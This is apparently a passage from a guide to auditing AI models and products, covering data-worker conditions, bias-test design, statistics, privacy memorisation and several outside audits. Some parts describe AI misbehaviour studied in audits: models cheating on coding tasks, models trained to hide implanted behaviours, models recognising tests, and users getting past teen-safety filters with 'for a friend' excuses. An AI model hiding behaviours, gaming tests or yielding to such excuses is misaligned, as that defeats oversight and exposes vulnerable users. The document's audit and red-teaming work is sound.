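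| Subcontracting | Invoices and supplier agreements | Who really gives them orders |

Payroll alone can be badly misleading about hourly pay. If a freelancer earns $30 for each hour of tasks but spends two unpaid hours waiting for each one, the payroll shows $30 an hour, while the real rate is $10.

Outlier's workers describe such waiting. *Sfruttati e sorvegliati* (Carrer, 2026) covers a report by two research groups, DiPLab and Reversing.Works, based on 35 interviews with workers in Europe. The platform released tasks in batches, and workers who did not get one earned nothing for their time online. Recruitment adverts had promised up to $30–40 an hour, but average earnings were about €1,200 a month. The researchers identified 16 tracking tools. On 27 October 2026, the privacy organisation noyb and others filed five complaints about the tracking with data protection authorities. The claims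 in these complaints remain allegations until the authorities rule.

### The Fairwork ratings of Sama

Fairwork scores companies out of 10, with two points each for pay, conditions, contracts, management and representation. Its researchers read public documents, question managers and interview workers in confidence. Outside reviewers score the evidence separately, and the company can respond before the score is final. A missing point means that Fairwork couldn't confirm compliance, but it doesn't prove a violation.

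Sama invited Fairwork to assess it in 2023. Sama first scored 0, then 5 after making 24 changes or commitments. For the follow-up, Fairwork (2025) asked to visit Sama's sites and survey all its staff, but Sama refused both requests. The researchers instead found 32 workers through unions, other contacts and social media. They could not confirm that Sama had carried out seven of the 24 changes or commitments, and its score fell to 3.

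Workers earned more than the legal minimum and got their wages on time, but some said they had to correct tasks, attend meetings or meet targets outside paid hours. Sama calculated its living wage without counting food for workers' dependants. It offered no permanent contracts and "benched" people without pay between contracts. Some workers said that managers bullied them and that they were afraid to complain.

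Sama answered with 22 changes or commitments. It rewrote its overtime policy to count meetings and corrections as paid time, raised its lowest monthly wage in Kenya by about 2%, to 30,805 shillings ($238), and promised that complaints would not affect contract renewals. Fairwork accepted the new overtime policy as sufficient for the minimum-wage point. That seems generous, since only later payroll records could show whether Sama paid workers according to the policy.

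A supplier may close before anyone can check its records. *Former Meta and OpenAI Contractor Sama Liquidates, Citing Lawsuits* (Perrigo, 2026) reported in November that Sama was winding down. An auditor should therefore copy the essential records while a supplier still exists, and ask the developer to keep its own.

### Moderators and disturbing material

Appen, by contrast, let researchers visit its Philippine site and survey its workers. In its report on that site, Fairwork (2025) gave the company 4 out of 10, based partly on 129 survey replies and 14 interviews. Of the workers surveyed, 57% worried about covering their living costs always or most of the time. One moderator said the graphic material had come to seem normal and appeared in dreams.

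Appen made 15 changes, including giving moderators access to counselling, ten extra paid days off and a tool that blurs images. But its managers admitted that when the blur hides too much, moderators have "no choice but to unblur the image" to finish the task. An auditor who only checked that the tool existed would miss this, so it is better to count how often moderators turn the blur off.

Developers and their suppliers also dispute who is responsible for the damage. *Meta Faces Fresh Pressure Over Content Moderators' Mental Health* (Ngugi, 2026) reported that moderators in Nairobi who worked on Meta's platforms were still pressing the company over their mental health in November 2026. A developer's contract with each supplier should therefore state who pays for moderators' treatment, including after they leave.

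### What interviews can estimate

An auditor without payroll records or access to the site can still collect contracts, payslips and job adverts from workers. Workers can also investigate their own workplaces, as 19 have done in the Data Workers' Inquiry, a research project in which they choose the questions. This prevents managers from picking whom the auditor meets.

Such evidence can show that a practice exists, but not reliably how common it is. If half of 32 randomly chosen workers reported unpaid overtime, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 33% to 67%. Sama's 32 were volunteers out of more than 3,000 employees, so the error could be larger, and nobody can calculate it. Total labelling hours are even harder to estimate, because an outsider doesn't know how many people worked on a model. An outside auditor can report a range of hourly pay and the complaints that several workers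 made independently, but should not publish a total for the model.

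## Testing the model

An auditor can't detect harms from electricity use or data work in a model's answers, but can detect many others. To test for most of these, the auditor needs only a paid connection to the model, which the hypothetical staffing firm already has. Collecting thousands of answers is cheap, but it is difficult to design a test whose results support the auditor's conclusions.

### From a harm to a number

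Suppose the auditor wants to know whether the model behind the hypothetical recruitment assistant puts people with career breaks at a disadvantage. The work takes six steps:

1. Define the harm. The model rates an applicant who took two years off as less suitable than one with the same skills and experience.
2. Choose an observable sign of it. Here that is the share of CVs the model recommends for an interview.
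3. Write the test. The auditor writes an instruction and makes two versions of each CV, with and without the break. Removing a two-year break either adds two years of experience or makes the applicant two years younger, so the auditor has to choose between these side effects and report the choice.
4. Draw the sample. The auditor picks CVs at random from all the occupations the firm recruits for, not just the CVs that are easy to edit.
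5. Score the answers. A program counts the recommendations.
6. State the uncertainty. If the model recommends 50% of the CVs without a break and 47% of those with one, and there are about 4,350 independent answers in each group, the true gap is probably between one and five percentage points.

Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that evaluating generative AI is a measurement problem familiar to social scientists. Nobody can observe democracy or ideology directly, so researchers first turn the vague idea into an explicit definition, then build an instrument to fit it. Separating these steps lets more people take part. For example, someone who spent two years caring for a parent can say whether the definition should cover illness as well as childcare, without reading the code that scores the answers.

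AI researchers often try to measure a concept without first defining it, according to Wallach and colleagues. Their examples include StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, two widely used benchmarks for stereotypes. Both relied on crowdworkers, who had no precise definition of a stereotype to follow and might disagree, for instance, about whether a factually true generalisation counts as one.

### Does the test measure the right thing?

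A test is valid if it measures what the auditor claims it measures. Wallach and colleagues list seven kinds of evidence for validity. For the hypothetical career-break test, they might look like this:

| Kind of validity | What the auditor would check |
|---|---|
| Face | Whether recruiters and people who have taken breaks find the test reasonable |
| Content | Whether it covers the main kinds of break, and nothing else, such as age |
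| Convergent | Whether another sound test of the same harm gives a similar result |
| Discriminant | Whether the result differs from a measure of something else, such as a preference for long CVs |
| Hypothesis | Whether the gap grows with the length of the break, as one would expect |
| Predictive | Whether the gap predicts which real applicants the model marks down |
| Consequential | Whether using the test does damage, for example by leading the developer to make the model ignore all dates, including those on expired licences |

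The same checks apply to tests of ability. For example, if several benchmarks measure mathematical reasoning, models' scores on them should partly converge, as *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) explains.

Many published tests come with little evidence that they measure what they claim to. For *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. About 78% of the benchmarks came with a definition of what they measured, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. Only 53.4% came with any evidence of validity, and only 16% of the papers used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. These figures rely on the experts' judgements, and the experts agreed only moderately on the 46 papers that two people read. Still, an auditor shouldn't assume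 that a benchmark is sound because it is well known.

### Matched-prompt tests for bias

In a matched-prompt test, the auditor sends a model requests that differ only in a marker of group membership, such as a name, and compares the answers. The design is the same as in older experiments that sent fictitious CVs to employers.

In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) ran this test on 14 models. They built 24,024 pairs of applicants for real entry-level jobs in the United States. The two applicants in a pair were identical except that one had a distinctively Black name and the other a distinctively White one. For each applicant, the model decided whether to offer a telephone interview. GPT-3.5, from 2023, chose White applicants 2.12 percentage points more often. Every newer model either showed no clear gap or favoured Black applicants, by up to 3.01 points. GPT-3.5 also favoured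 men, while most of the newer models favoured women.

Gao and colleagues suggest that the reversal came from changes in how developers train models after the initial stage. They may be right, but they did not test this explanation, and their panel includes only one model from 2023.

In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) sent 40,726 requests about hiring, lending and medical triage to five recent models, changing only the applicant's name. None of their 36 planned comparisons between groups remained statistically significant after they corrected for multiple comparisons.

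In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) made 12 versions of each of 2,484 CVs and had five models estimate a salary for each version, acting as either an ordinary recruiter or a senior expert. The average estimate was higher for the male versions in all ten combinations of model and role, by 0.98% to 2.82%.

But the male and female versions also differed in wording. One example calls the man a "technical lead" and the woman a "people manager", and an employer might have reasons to pay those roles differently. Keita and colleagues therefore repeated the test on 300 CVs with identical descriptions. A male name, title and pronouns still raised the estimate in three of four models in the ordinary recruiter's role, but in only one in the senior expert's role.

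These results conflict less than they seem to. A model can invite men and women to interview equally often and still suggest lower salaries for the women. Keita and colleagues also used older models, including GPT-3.5. An auditor of the hypothetical assistant's model should test the decisions the firm will use it for and not assume which group the model will disadvantage.

### How many answers a test needs

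The number depends on the size of the gap the auditor wants to be able to find. Suppose the model recommends 50% of one group and 47% of another. The auditor wants 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting this gap. The auditor also works at the 5% significance level, which means accepting a 5% chance of reporting a gap when none exists. If the groups consist of unrelated CVs, then

answers per group = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

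= 7.85 × (0.2500 + 0.2491) / 0.0009 ≈ 4,350

The 7.85 comes from the chosen power and significance level, as (1.96 + 0.84)². Halving the gap roughly quadruples the number of answers needed.

Matched pairs may need far fewer, because both CVs in a pair have the same strengths and weaknesses and usually get the same answer. Only the pairs with different answers carry information about the gap:

number of pairs ≈ 7.85 × share of pairs with different answers / gap²

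In the test by Gao and colleagues, GPT-3.5 gave different answers in 5.8% of the pairs. At that rate, an auditor could detect a gap of three percentage points with about 500 pairs, which is 1,000 answers instead of the 8,700 needed without pairing. A small Llama model gave different answers in 15% of pairs, which would raise the requirement to about 1,300 pairs. If half the pairs got different answers, as unrelated CVs would, pairing would not reduce the number of answers needed. The auditor can estimate how often answers differ within a pair from a pilot of a few hundred pairs.

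An auditor who makes 500 pairs by putting different names on 12 CVs learns a lot about those CVs but little about applicants in general, because copies of the same CV are not independent evidence.

Testing many groups increases the chance of false alarms. With 36 comparisons at the 5% level and no real gaps, the auditor should still expect about two (36 × 0.05 = 1.8). The report should therefore give the total number of comparisons, including those that found no gap.

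### When a test finds nothing

A model that leaks no personal data in 1,000 trials may still leak some in use. If the true rate were 0.3%, the chance of seeing no leak in 1,000 independent trials would be 0.997¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 5%. So the auditor can rule out rates above roughly 0.3% with 95% confidence, but not lower ones. In a service with a million conversations, a rate of 0.3% would mean 3,000 leaks. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below one in a million, the auditor would need about three million trials without a leak.

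This arithmetic is also valid only if the trials resemble real conversations. A thousand polite questions, for example, provide little evidence of how the model will respond when someone tries to extract a stranger's CV.

An auditor can check a bias test by planting a known difference in the data and seeing whether the analysis finds it. Vohra and Ravikiran added artificial gaps to their triage rankings. They estimated a planted gap of 0.50 places at 0.48, but their estimate for a gap of 0.10 was too uncertain to distinguish from zero. Their failure to find bias in those rankings is therefore good evidence against large gaps but weak evidence against small ones.

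### When another model does the scoring

Reading 50,000 chat answers is tedious, so auditors often use a judge model to score them. Bean and colleagues found that 17.1% of the benchmarks they reviewed used one for at least part of the scoring. But *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) shows that the share of answers the judge flags is an unbiased estimate of the true rate only if the judge is perfect.

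Suppose that a judge catches 90% of harmful answers (its sensitivity) and clears 97% of harmless ones (its specificity), and that it flags 6% of all answers. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) gives the correction, which *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) traces to a 1978 paper by Rogan and Gladen:

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

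= (0.06 + 0.97 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.97 − 1) = 0.03 / 0.87 ≈ 3.4%

In 1,000 answers, about 34 are harmful, and the judge flags 31 of them. It also flags 29 of the 966 harmless answers, so nearly half of the answers it flags are harmless.

People have to label a sample of answers by hand to measure how often the judge errs, and a small sample makes the correction imprecise. If the auditor estimated the 97% from 300 harmless answers, the true figure could plausibly be from 95% to 99%. The corrected rate would then range from 1.2% to 5.6%.

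A judge's errors can also create an apparent difference in harm rates between groups. Suppose that 3.4% of the answers are harmful in both standard English and a dialect, but the judge correctly labels only 94% of the harmless dialect answers as harmless. It would flag 6% of the standard English answers as harmful and about 9% of the dialect ones. The auditor therefore needs hand-labelled answers from each group.

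### Languages and dialects

An applicant who writes to the hypothetical assistant in a regional dialect may get worse answers than one who writes in the standard language. An auditor can test for this by asking the model the same questions in both.

*Benchmarking Bengali Dialectal Bias* (2026) used software to translate questions from standard Bengali into dialects, producing a benchmark of 4,000 questions in nine dialects. The study tested 19 open models and scored 68,395 answers using several judge models, with people as a fallback. It found systematic differences between dialects. Translation is a weak point of any such design because a model's poor answer to a garbled question will look like bias, so native speakers should check a random sample of the translations.

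Even with good translations, a model might react to dialect simply as bad spelling. *Large Language Models Discriminate Against Speakers of German Dialects* (2025) tested this possibility by changing each word of standard German text with a probability of 50% and comparing the models' reactions to the corrupted text with their reactions to real dialect. It concluded that unfamiliar spelling alone could not account for the bias against dialect.

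It also helps to know which features of a dialect cause errors. *Analyzing Dialectical Biases in LLMs for Knowledge and Reasoning Benchmarks* (2025) examines whether specific grammatical rules explain why models do worse on varieties such as African American English. Several dialects share many of these rules, so fixing the problem for one dialect might improve results for others.

### Personal data from training

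*What Should LLMs Forget?* (Staufer, 2025) defines personal data in a model as a recoverable link between a person, a property and a value, such as a woman's name, the property "telephone number" and the digits. The usual test is to give the model the words just before a personal detail in a passage from its training data and check whether it completes the passage correctly.

In *Personal Information Parroting in Language Models*, Subramani, Ghate and Diab (2026) tested whether language models would repeat 483 email addresses, telephone numbers and IP addresses. The open model Pythia-6.9b repeated 13.6% of them exactly, and the smallest model in the same family repeated 2.7%.

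But a correct completion may be a guess. If the passage mentions Maria Silva, a model could produce mariasilva@gmail.com without having seen it. In *Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?*, Luo, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured how much each detail overlapped with the prompt, on a scale from 0 to 1. They tested three open models in 32 languages. The largest model reproduced 1.08% of the email addresses and 0.23% of the telephone numbers. The average overlap was 0.90 for the addresses it got right and 0.50 for those it got wrong. Among cases with little overlap, the success rate was almost zero.

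They conclude that earlier tests substantially overestimated the privacy risk. This is persuasive for the models they tested, but those are small and of an older design. Subramani and colleagues found that larger models memorised more, so a current commercial model needs its own test.

An auditor of such a model rarely has its training data. The auditor can instead test the model on two groups: people whose details were online before its training ended, and people whose details appeared only afterwards. If the model gets the details right equally often for both groups, it is guessing them.

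### Robustness

Mökander and colleagues describe robustness as how well a model copes with unexpected prompts and unusual cases. They ask what a robustness score of 7 out of 10 would mean. Checking whether a particular finding holds when the test changes slightly is usually more informative than assigning such a score.

Vohra and Ravikiran checked a study of charitable aid in which models favoured minority applicants when rating them one at a time but penalised some of them when ranking applicants side by side. In their own test, models rated each application from 1 to 5, made a yes-or-no decision, or ranked four candidates. The reversal did not appear in hiring, lending or triage. Rewording the hiring-test instructions in two ways made no detectable difference.

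The order of the candidates did affect their rankings. A candidate listed first gained 0.11 places on average. This was about twice the largest effect of race, but the estimates were too imprecise to show reliably that the two effects differ. The hypothetical recruitment assistant ranks up to 200 CVs at once, so its auditor should submit the same CVs in many shuffled orders and measure how much each one's rank changes.

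In one part of the test, rewording seemed to create a gap of 0.32 rating points against applicants with Black names. Vohra and Ravikiran then noticed that the groups had received different applications. When they compared matching applications, the gap shrank to 0.01. An auditor who changes several things at once can easily publish a mistake like this.

### Red teaming with the people affected

In red teaming for bias, people who have experienced a prejudice may recognise forms of it that others would miss.

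In *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping*, Kim, Lim and colleagues (2026) worked with 20 students and graduates of South Korean universities outside Seoul, whom employers and others often treat as less capable. Each participant had 45 minutes to get a chatbot to produce stereotypes about such graduates. They made 82 attempts in total and judged 52 successful, 14 ambiguous and 16 unsuccessful.

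The participants were trying to make the chatbots fail, so the 63% figure does not show how often chatbots fail in ordinary use. The participants also scored their own attempts, and the study had no comparison group of outsiders, so it cannot show that insiders find more failures. An auditor can still turn its specific examples into a systematic test. For instance, university location would be easy to vary on a CV, but an American or European auditor might never think of it.

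The testing sharply increased participants' distress and made them feel worse about how others saw their group, though their individual self-esteem did not change measurably. Five had reactions that led the researchers to recommend follow-up support. These harms occurred even though the researchers had screened out people at particular risk, monitored the sessions and offered counselling. An auditor who skips such precautions to save money could harm the people the audit is meant to protect.

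In late 2024, Singapore's media development authority, IMDA, and the non-profit Humane Intelligence tried this approach on a larger scale, testing how well language models handle Asian languages and cultures. Campaign Asia reports that 54 specialists from nine countries produced 1,335 successful attacks on four models, and that 86.1% of the bias incidents took only one prompt. So ordinary users could run into most of these problems by accident. In the next round, described in IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge* (2026), over 80 participants from 14 Asian countries tested finished applications for data leaks.

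### AI agents as auditors

An AI agent can hold thousands of conversations that a human team would not have time for. Anthropic's open-source tool Petri uses an "auditor" model to simulate situations and talk to the model under test. A judge model then scores the transcripts for behaviour such as deception and flattery. Anthropic has used Petri to assess every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5. The first tests covered 14 leading models, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic launches Petri, an open-source tool for automated AI model safety audits*. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) describes 70 new scenarios.

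Simulated situations can look artificial. Anthropic measured how often a judge model mistook a simulated transcript for the real one. In scenarios that tempted a model to cheat on coding tasks, this happened 4.6% of the time. The rate rose to 32.8% when the auditor model had real instructions, tools and code to work with. An agent that tests the hypothetical recruitment assistant's model should therefore work from the firm's actual adverts and instructions.

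Researchers can find out what such agents miss by giving them models with known faults. *AuditBench* (2026) describes 56 models with implanted hidden behaviours, including some models trained not to disclose them. An investigator agent searched for these behaviours with different tools. Tools that worked well on their own often failed to help the agent. Its success also depended heavily on how the researchers had implanted the behaviour.

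These projects mostly concern deception and similar faults, not discrimination or privacy. The same arrangement could work for social harms. For example, an agent could pose as 500 applicants with different backgrounds and ask about pay. But the agent would choose its questions as a model does, so it might miss ones that a person with limited English would actually write.

### Signs that a result is misleading

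| Failure | Sign | Precaution |
|---|---|---|
| The wording decides the result | The gap changes when the auditor rephrases the request or reorders the options | Use several phrasings and report all of them |
| The benchmark leaked into training | The model does much better on published questions than on new ones of equal difficulty | Write new questions |
| The developer tuned the model to the measure | The gap disappears in the published test but not in a close variant | Keep part of the test secret |
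| The model recognises the test | It behaves differently when the test is disguised | Make the test resemble ordinary use |
| The version changes during the audit | The answers to a fixed set of prompts shift from one day to the next | Record the version and repeat the fixed set daily |

Prompt wording can affect results, although two rewordings made no difference in the hiring test by Vohra and Ravikiran. Keita and colleagues cite an earlier study in which acceptance rates shifted across 820 prompt templates.

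Old test questions are hard to keep out of a model's training data when researchers reuse them. Bean and colleagues found that 38.2% of benchmarks took material from earlier benchmarks or human exams, which a model may already have seen.

Mökander and colleagues quote Goodhart's law as a warning that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. For example, a developer might tune a model to pass a test by training it until it treats the names Emily and Lakisha alike. The model might still mark down a member of a society for Black engineers, and a test that used only names would miss it.

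It is hard to establish whether a model has recognised a test. Vohra and Ravikiran showed each model a request it had received earlier and asked what the request had been for. When the candidates had identical CVs and different names, the models identified a fairness test in 89% of open answers and in every multiple-choice answer. They also ranked the candidates equally every time. The models did the same when the candidates differed only in a hobby or a neighbourhood, so the equal rankings may not be a response to recognising a fairness test.

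Vohra and Ravikiran then disguised the test by mixing CVs of different quality. Only 2% of the open answers now identified a fairness test, although 70% of the multiple-choice answers did. The multiple-choice question probably suggested the answer, because 74% of the answers to it identified a fairness test even for requests with no contrast between groups. An auditor who wants to know whether a model recognises a test should ask an open question.

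A change of version can reverse a finding. Gao and colleagues found that OpenAI's GPT-3.5 favoured White applicants by 2.12 points, while GPT-4o-mini favoured Black applicants by 0.61 points and GPT-5.4-mini showed no clear gap. If the developer switches versions during the audit of the hypothetical assistant's model, the auditor should not pool the answers from before and after the switch.

### Does bias mean anything without a context?

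Some differences in treatment are fair in one job and unfair in another. An employer may reasonably prefer a translator who is fluent in German, but has much less reason to require fluency of someone who packs boxes. Mökander and colleagues acknowledge that fairness depends on context in this way. A critic could therefore say that testing a model for bias is meaningless until someone has given it a particular use.

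Mökander and colleagues reply that a model audit makes claims about the model more precise and helps other companies design their products, but does not certify the model as ethical. An auditor can report, for example, that a model recommends applicants with a career break three percentage points less often in 24 named occupations. An employer, a court or a legislator can then judge whether the difference is unjust for a particular job.

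The reply is convincing when a test finds a difference, but less so when it finds none. Keita and colleagues cite a study in which simple instructions against bias stopped working once the researchers added realistic details about the hiring process. Interview rates then differed by up to 12 percentage points, in favour of Black and female candidates. Testing with a bare prompt would have made those models look fairer than they were. The auditor of the hypothetical recruitment assistant can therefore use a model's bad test result to decide what to test first in the product, but should not skip a product test because the model did well.

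## Testing the product and its effects on people

The hypothetical staffing firm uses the developer's model with its own instructions and data, and with a team of recruiters who work to deadlines. A test of the model alone covers none of these additions.

Mökander and colleagues split an application audit into two parts. In the functionality audit, the auditor checks whether the product's purpose is lawful and ethical, and whether it fits the uses for which the developer offers the model. In the impact audit, the auditor examines only how the product affects people and the environment, regardless of its design or the intentions behind it.

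### Is the product allowed to do this?

Auditors should consider a product's purpose first, because how well it works doesn't matter if nobody should be selling it. The EU's AI Act bans most software that infers emotions at work. If the staffing firm added a feature that scored how nervous applicants looked in a video interview, there would be little point in measuring whether it was equally accurate for men and women. Solaiman and colleagues similarly think their own methods cannot justify uses of AI that violate people's rights.

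The auditor then compares each function of the product with the developer's usage policy. For the hypothetical recruitment assistant, the comparison might look like this:

| Function | Is the purpose lawful? | Does the developer's policy allow it? | What the auditor still has to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drafting job adverts | Yes | Yes | Whether anyone reads an advert before it goes out |
| Ranking CVs | Yes, with extra duties in the EU | Only if a person reviews every rejection | Whether recruiters open the rejected CVs |
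| Answering applicants by chat | Yes | Yes, if applicants know they are talking to software | Whether the chat window tells them |

The last column is necessary because a product with an acceptable purpose on paper can have a different one in practice. Suppose that, according to the firm's logs, recruiters rejected 800 applicants last month and opened only 240 of their CVs. The firm then rejected the other 560 without the review that the developer requires, and an auditor could not have discovered this by testing the rankings.

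The auditor also checks whether the firm oversells the assistant. If the firm claims on its website that the assistant "finds the best person for the job", the auditor asks for evidence and compares the claim with the developer's documented limitations. If the developer has documented no limitations or published no policy on hiring, the auditor should report that gap rather than assume that using the assistant for hiring is allowed.

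### Counting who gets shortlisted

The impact audit of the hypothetical assistant starts with a year of real shortlists. Out of 1,000 applicants in group A, the assistant shortlisted 300, and out of 1,000 in group B it shortlisted 225. The impact ratio is one group's selection rate divided by that of the group with the highest rate:

impact ratio = 22.5% / 30% = 0.75

This is below the 0.80 of the American four-fifths rule, which helps an auditor decide what to investigate but doesn't prove discrimination.

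The ratio also takes no account of luck. For that, the auditor calculates a z-score, which is the gap between the two rates divided by the typical size of a gap that chance alone would produce:

z = (p₁ − p₂) / √[p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)]

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two selection rates, n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of applicants, and p is the rate for both groups together, 525 out of 2,000, or 26.25%. So z = 0.075 / 0.0197 ≈ 3.8. If the assistant treated the groups alike, a gap this large would turn up about once in 7,000 audits. Auditors usually take a z-score above 1.96, the threshold for significance at the 5% level, as evidence of a real difference.

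A smaller firm might have only 100 applicants in each group and shortlist 30 from one and 22 from the other. The impact ratio is 0.73, which looks slightly worse, but z is only about 1.3. Chance alone would produce a gap that large in about one audit out of five, so the evidence is weak. The auditor should collect more data before accusing the firm or clearing it.

| Group A shortlisted | Group B shortlisted | Impact ratio | Plausible range of the true ratio (95%) | z |
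|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 of 1,000 | 225 of 1,000 | 0.75 | 0.65 to 0.87 | 3.8 |
| 30 of 100 | 22 of 100 | 0.73 | 0.46 to 1.18 | 1.3 |
| 3,000 of 10,000 | 2,700 of 10,000 | 0.90 | 0.86 to 0.94 | 4.7 |

We can conclude little from the 0.80 line alone, as the ranges show. With 1,000 applicants in each group, the gap is almost certainly not due to chance, but the true ratio could still be above 0.80. With 10,000 in each, the firm comfortably meets the rule, yet 300 fewer people in group B reached the shortlist than would have if both groups had had the same rate.

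The ratio also depends on which outcome the auditor counts. In the first row, 70% of group A and 77.5% of group B were unsuccessful, a ratio of 0.90. An auditor should therefore publish the raw counts.

Totals can mislead in another way. The firm's 300 and 225 could come from these two vacancies:

| | Group A | Group B | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse job, 35% shortlisted | 280 of 800 | 175 of 500 | 1.00 |
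| Office job, 10% shortlisted | 20 of 200 | 50 of 500 | 1.00 |
| Both together | 300 of 1,000 | 225 of 1,000 | 0.75 |

In this version, the assistant shortlists both groups at the same rate for each job, and the gap arises because more people in group B applied for the job that was harder to get. The combined ratio can also look acceptable when almost nobody from group B was shortlisted for one of the jobs. The auditor should therefore calculate the ratio for each type of job before combining them. If group B mostly applied for office jobs because the warehouse adverts put them off, the adverts are at fault, and the auditor will not be able to tell this from the shortlists.

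### Testing news answers from outside

*News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025) is one of the largest outside tests of chatbots' answers. It was produced by the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters.

Between 24 May and 10 June 2025, 22 broadcasters in 18 countries asked the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity the same 30 questions in 14 languages. The questions, such as how many people had died in the Myanmar earthquake, came from real searches. The organisers hid the assistants' names, and 271 journalists then rated 2,709 answers for accuracy, sourcing, context, editorialising and the separation of fact from opinion.

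They found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers, but not all of these problems were factual errors. Sourcing problems were the most common, affecting 31% of answers, and an answer could fail on sourcing simply by giving no direct source. Significant accuracy problems affected 20%. Gemini raised the overall average considerably, with significant problems in 76% of its answers, compared with 30% to 37% for the other three.

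The test differed from ordinary use in two ways. Each question began with a request to use the broadcaster's own material where possible, and broadcasters that normally block AI companies from their websites lifted the blocks during the test. A person who asks the same question without naming a broadcaster may get a better or worse answer.

The raters also worked for organisations with a grievance against AI companies, which the EBU and BBC accuse of using news content without permission. Hiding the assistants' names kept the journalists from favouring one company over another, but they could still have rated all four harshly. The organisers reduced this risk by defining each rating in advance and having project teams check every significant problem for evidence.

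The BBC had run a similar test some months earlier, and the share of answers with significant problems fell from 51% to 37% between its two rounds. By the time the later report came out in October 2025, OpenAI had replaced the default model in ChatGPT. Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) still repeated the 45% figure in July 2026, 13 months after the broadcasters had collected the answers. Anyone who quotes such a figure should give the month of the test as well as the month of the report.

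### Election answers, and which version to test

Combined scores cause the same confusion in tests of election answers. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports that Forum AI asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok more than 3,100 questions about the news. Of the answers about elections, 90% failed on accuracy, bias or choice of sources, but only about 36% contained a factual error. The factual error rate matters much more to a voter who wants to know where to vote.

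Many auditors send questions through the interface companies provide for software developers, because a program can then send thousands of them. In January 2024, about 50 experts, including election officials, tested five models this way and rated half of the answers inaccurate. The organisers acknowledged in the Las Vegas Sun article *AI doesn't have all the answers* that the developer interface doesn't always give the same answers as the public chatbot, which may have extra instructions, web search or filters.

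If auditors test a model through its developer interface, the company can object that they tested something no voter uses. The objection is fair if the report is about the public chatbot, and auditors can address it by manually asking the public version a random sample of the same questions. It is much weaker for products that other companies build on the developer interface, because their users do get those answers unless the builder has added safeguards.

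Even a product's public version can change during a test. States United's *AI and Elections* began with 497 answers from Google's AI search and ChatGPT in six US states, collected in September and October 2025. Around 2 February 2026, Google's AI began replacing written summaries with lists of links, more often for election questions than for others. A list of links can't contain a false sentence, so an auditor who averaged the answers from before and after the change could report that accuracy had improved when Google had only replaced summaries with links.

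States United asked Google's AI why its format had changed. The AI gave accuracy as a reason, but also making AI search more profitable. An auditor should grade such a reply like any other output and ask the company the same question.

Two people may also get different answers on the same day. Hsu's *Voters Are Asking A.I. About Elections. The Answers Can Vary by User* describes researchers who are studying this variation and think it is too early to conclude that chatbots are systematically biased. ISD's *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026) examines gaps between languages. An auditor who tests only in English from one new account will miss both kinds of difference.

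### Teenage personas

For *Is ChatGPT a real or fake friend?*, the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group, tested how ChatGPT treats vulnerable children. Researchers invented three 13-year-olds: one depressed, one fixated on losing weight and one curious about alcohol and drugs. They opened an account for each and wrote 20 prompts per child. They then sent all 60 prompts through the developer interface 20 times, which gave 1,200 answers.

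In CommBox's *Fake friend*, researchers judged 638 of the answers (53%) harmful. Of those, 297 also suggested follow-ups, some of which encouraged the child to continue with the dangerous subject.

The 1,200 answers come from only 60 prompts, all chosen for severe harms, so the 53% does not estimate how often ChatGPT harms teenagers. Repeating each prompt is still useful, because a model that refuses nine times may comply on the tenth. The result is good evidence that a child who asked such questions could easily get a harmful answer, at least through the developer interface. Requests sent that way are not linked to a user's account, so any protection that relies on the age listed there may not have been active.

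Repeating the same test design can show whether a product is improving. According to CCDH slides published by Better Internet for Kids (2026), GPT-5, released in August 2025 with a new approach to safety, gave harmful answers to 53% of prompts about self-harm, eating disorders and drugs, compared with 43% for GPT-4. (The earlier 53% figure came from a separate test.) CCDH also reports that users could get past the filters by claiming that a question was "for a friend" or for a presentation. Audits of products for young people should test such excuses, because real teenagers would probably try them.

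### Counting images that people really made

CCDH's audit of Grok, the chatbot built into the social network X, measured what the product had already done, whereas the persona test measures what a product might do. According to MLex's *X's Grok chatbot generated 3 million sexualized deepfakes in 11 days* (2026), CCDH drew a random sample of 20,000 images from the more than 4.6 million that Grok had publicly posted over 11 days, and classified the sample with the help of AI.

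The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reports that 12,995 of 20,000 sampled images (65%) were sexualised, which scales up to about 3 million across all the images. The New York Times separately counted at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women over nine days. The two totals don't contradict each other because they cover different periods and different people.

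With a random sample this large, the estimate of 3 million could be off by only about 30,000 either way through chance. The estimate for children is less certain. CCDH put it at around 23,000 images, which corresponds to about 100 in the sample, and through chance alone the true figure could be anywhere from about 19,000 to 28,000. Classification errors also matter more for this estimate. If the software wrongly labelled one image in 1,000 as a sexualised child and nobody corrected the errors, about 20 of those 100 would be mistakes.

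Particle.news' *Report Says Grok Flooded X With 3 Million Sexualized Images* reports that CCDH did not look at the prompts or the original photographs and did not determine whether anyone had consented. The audit therefore can't show how many of the 3 million images depict a real person without their consent. The sample also leaves out images that people made privately.

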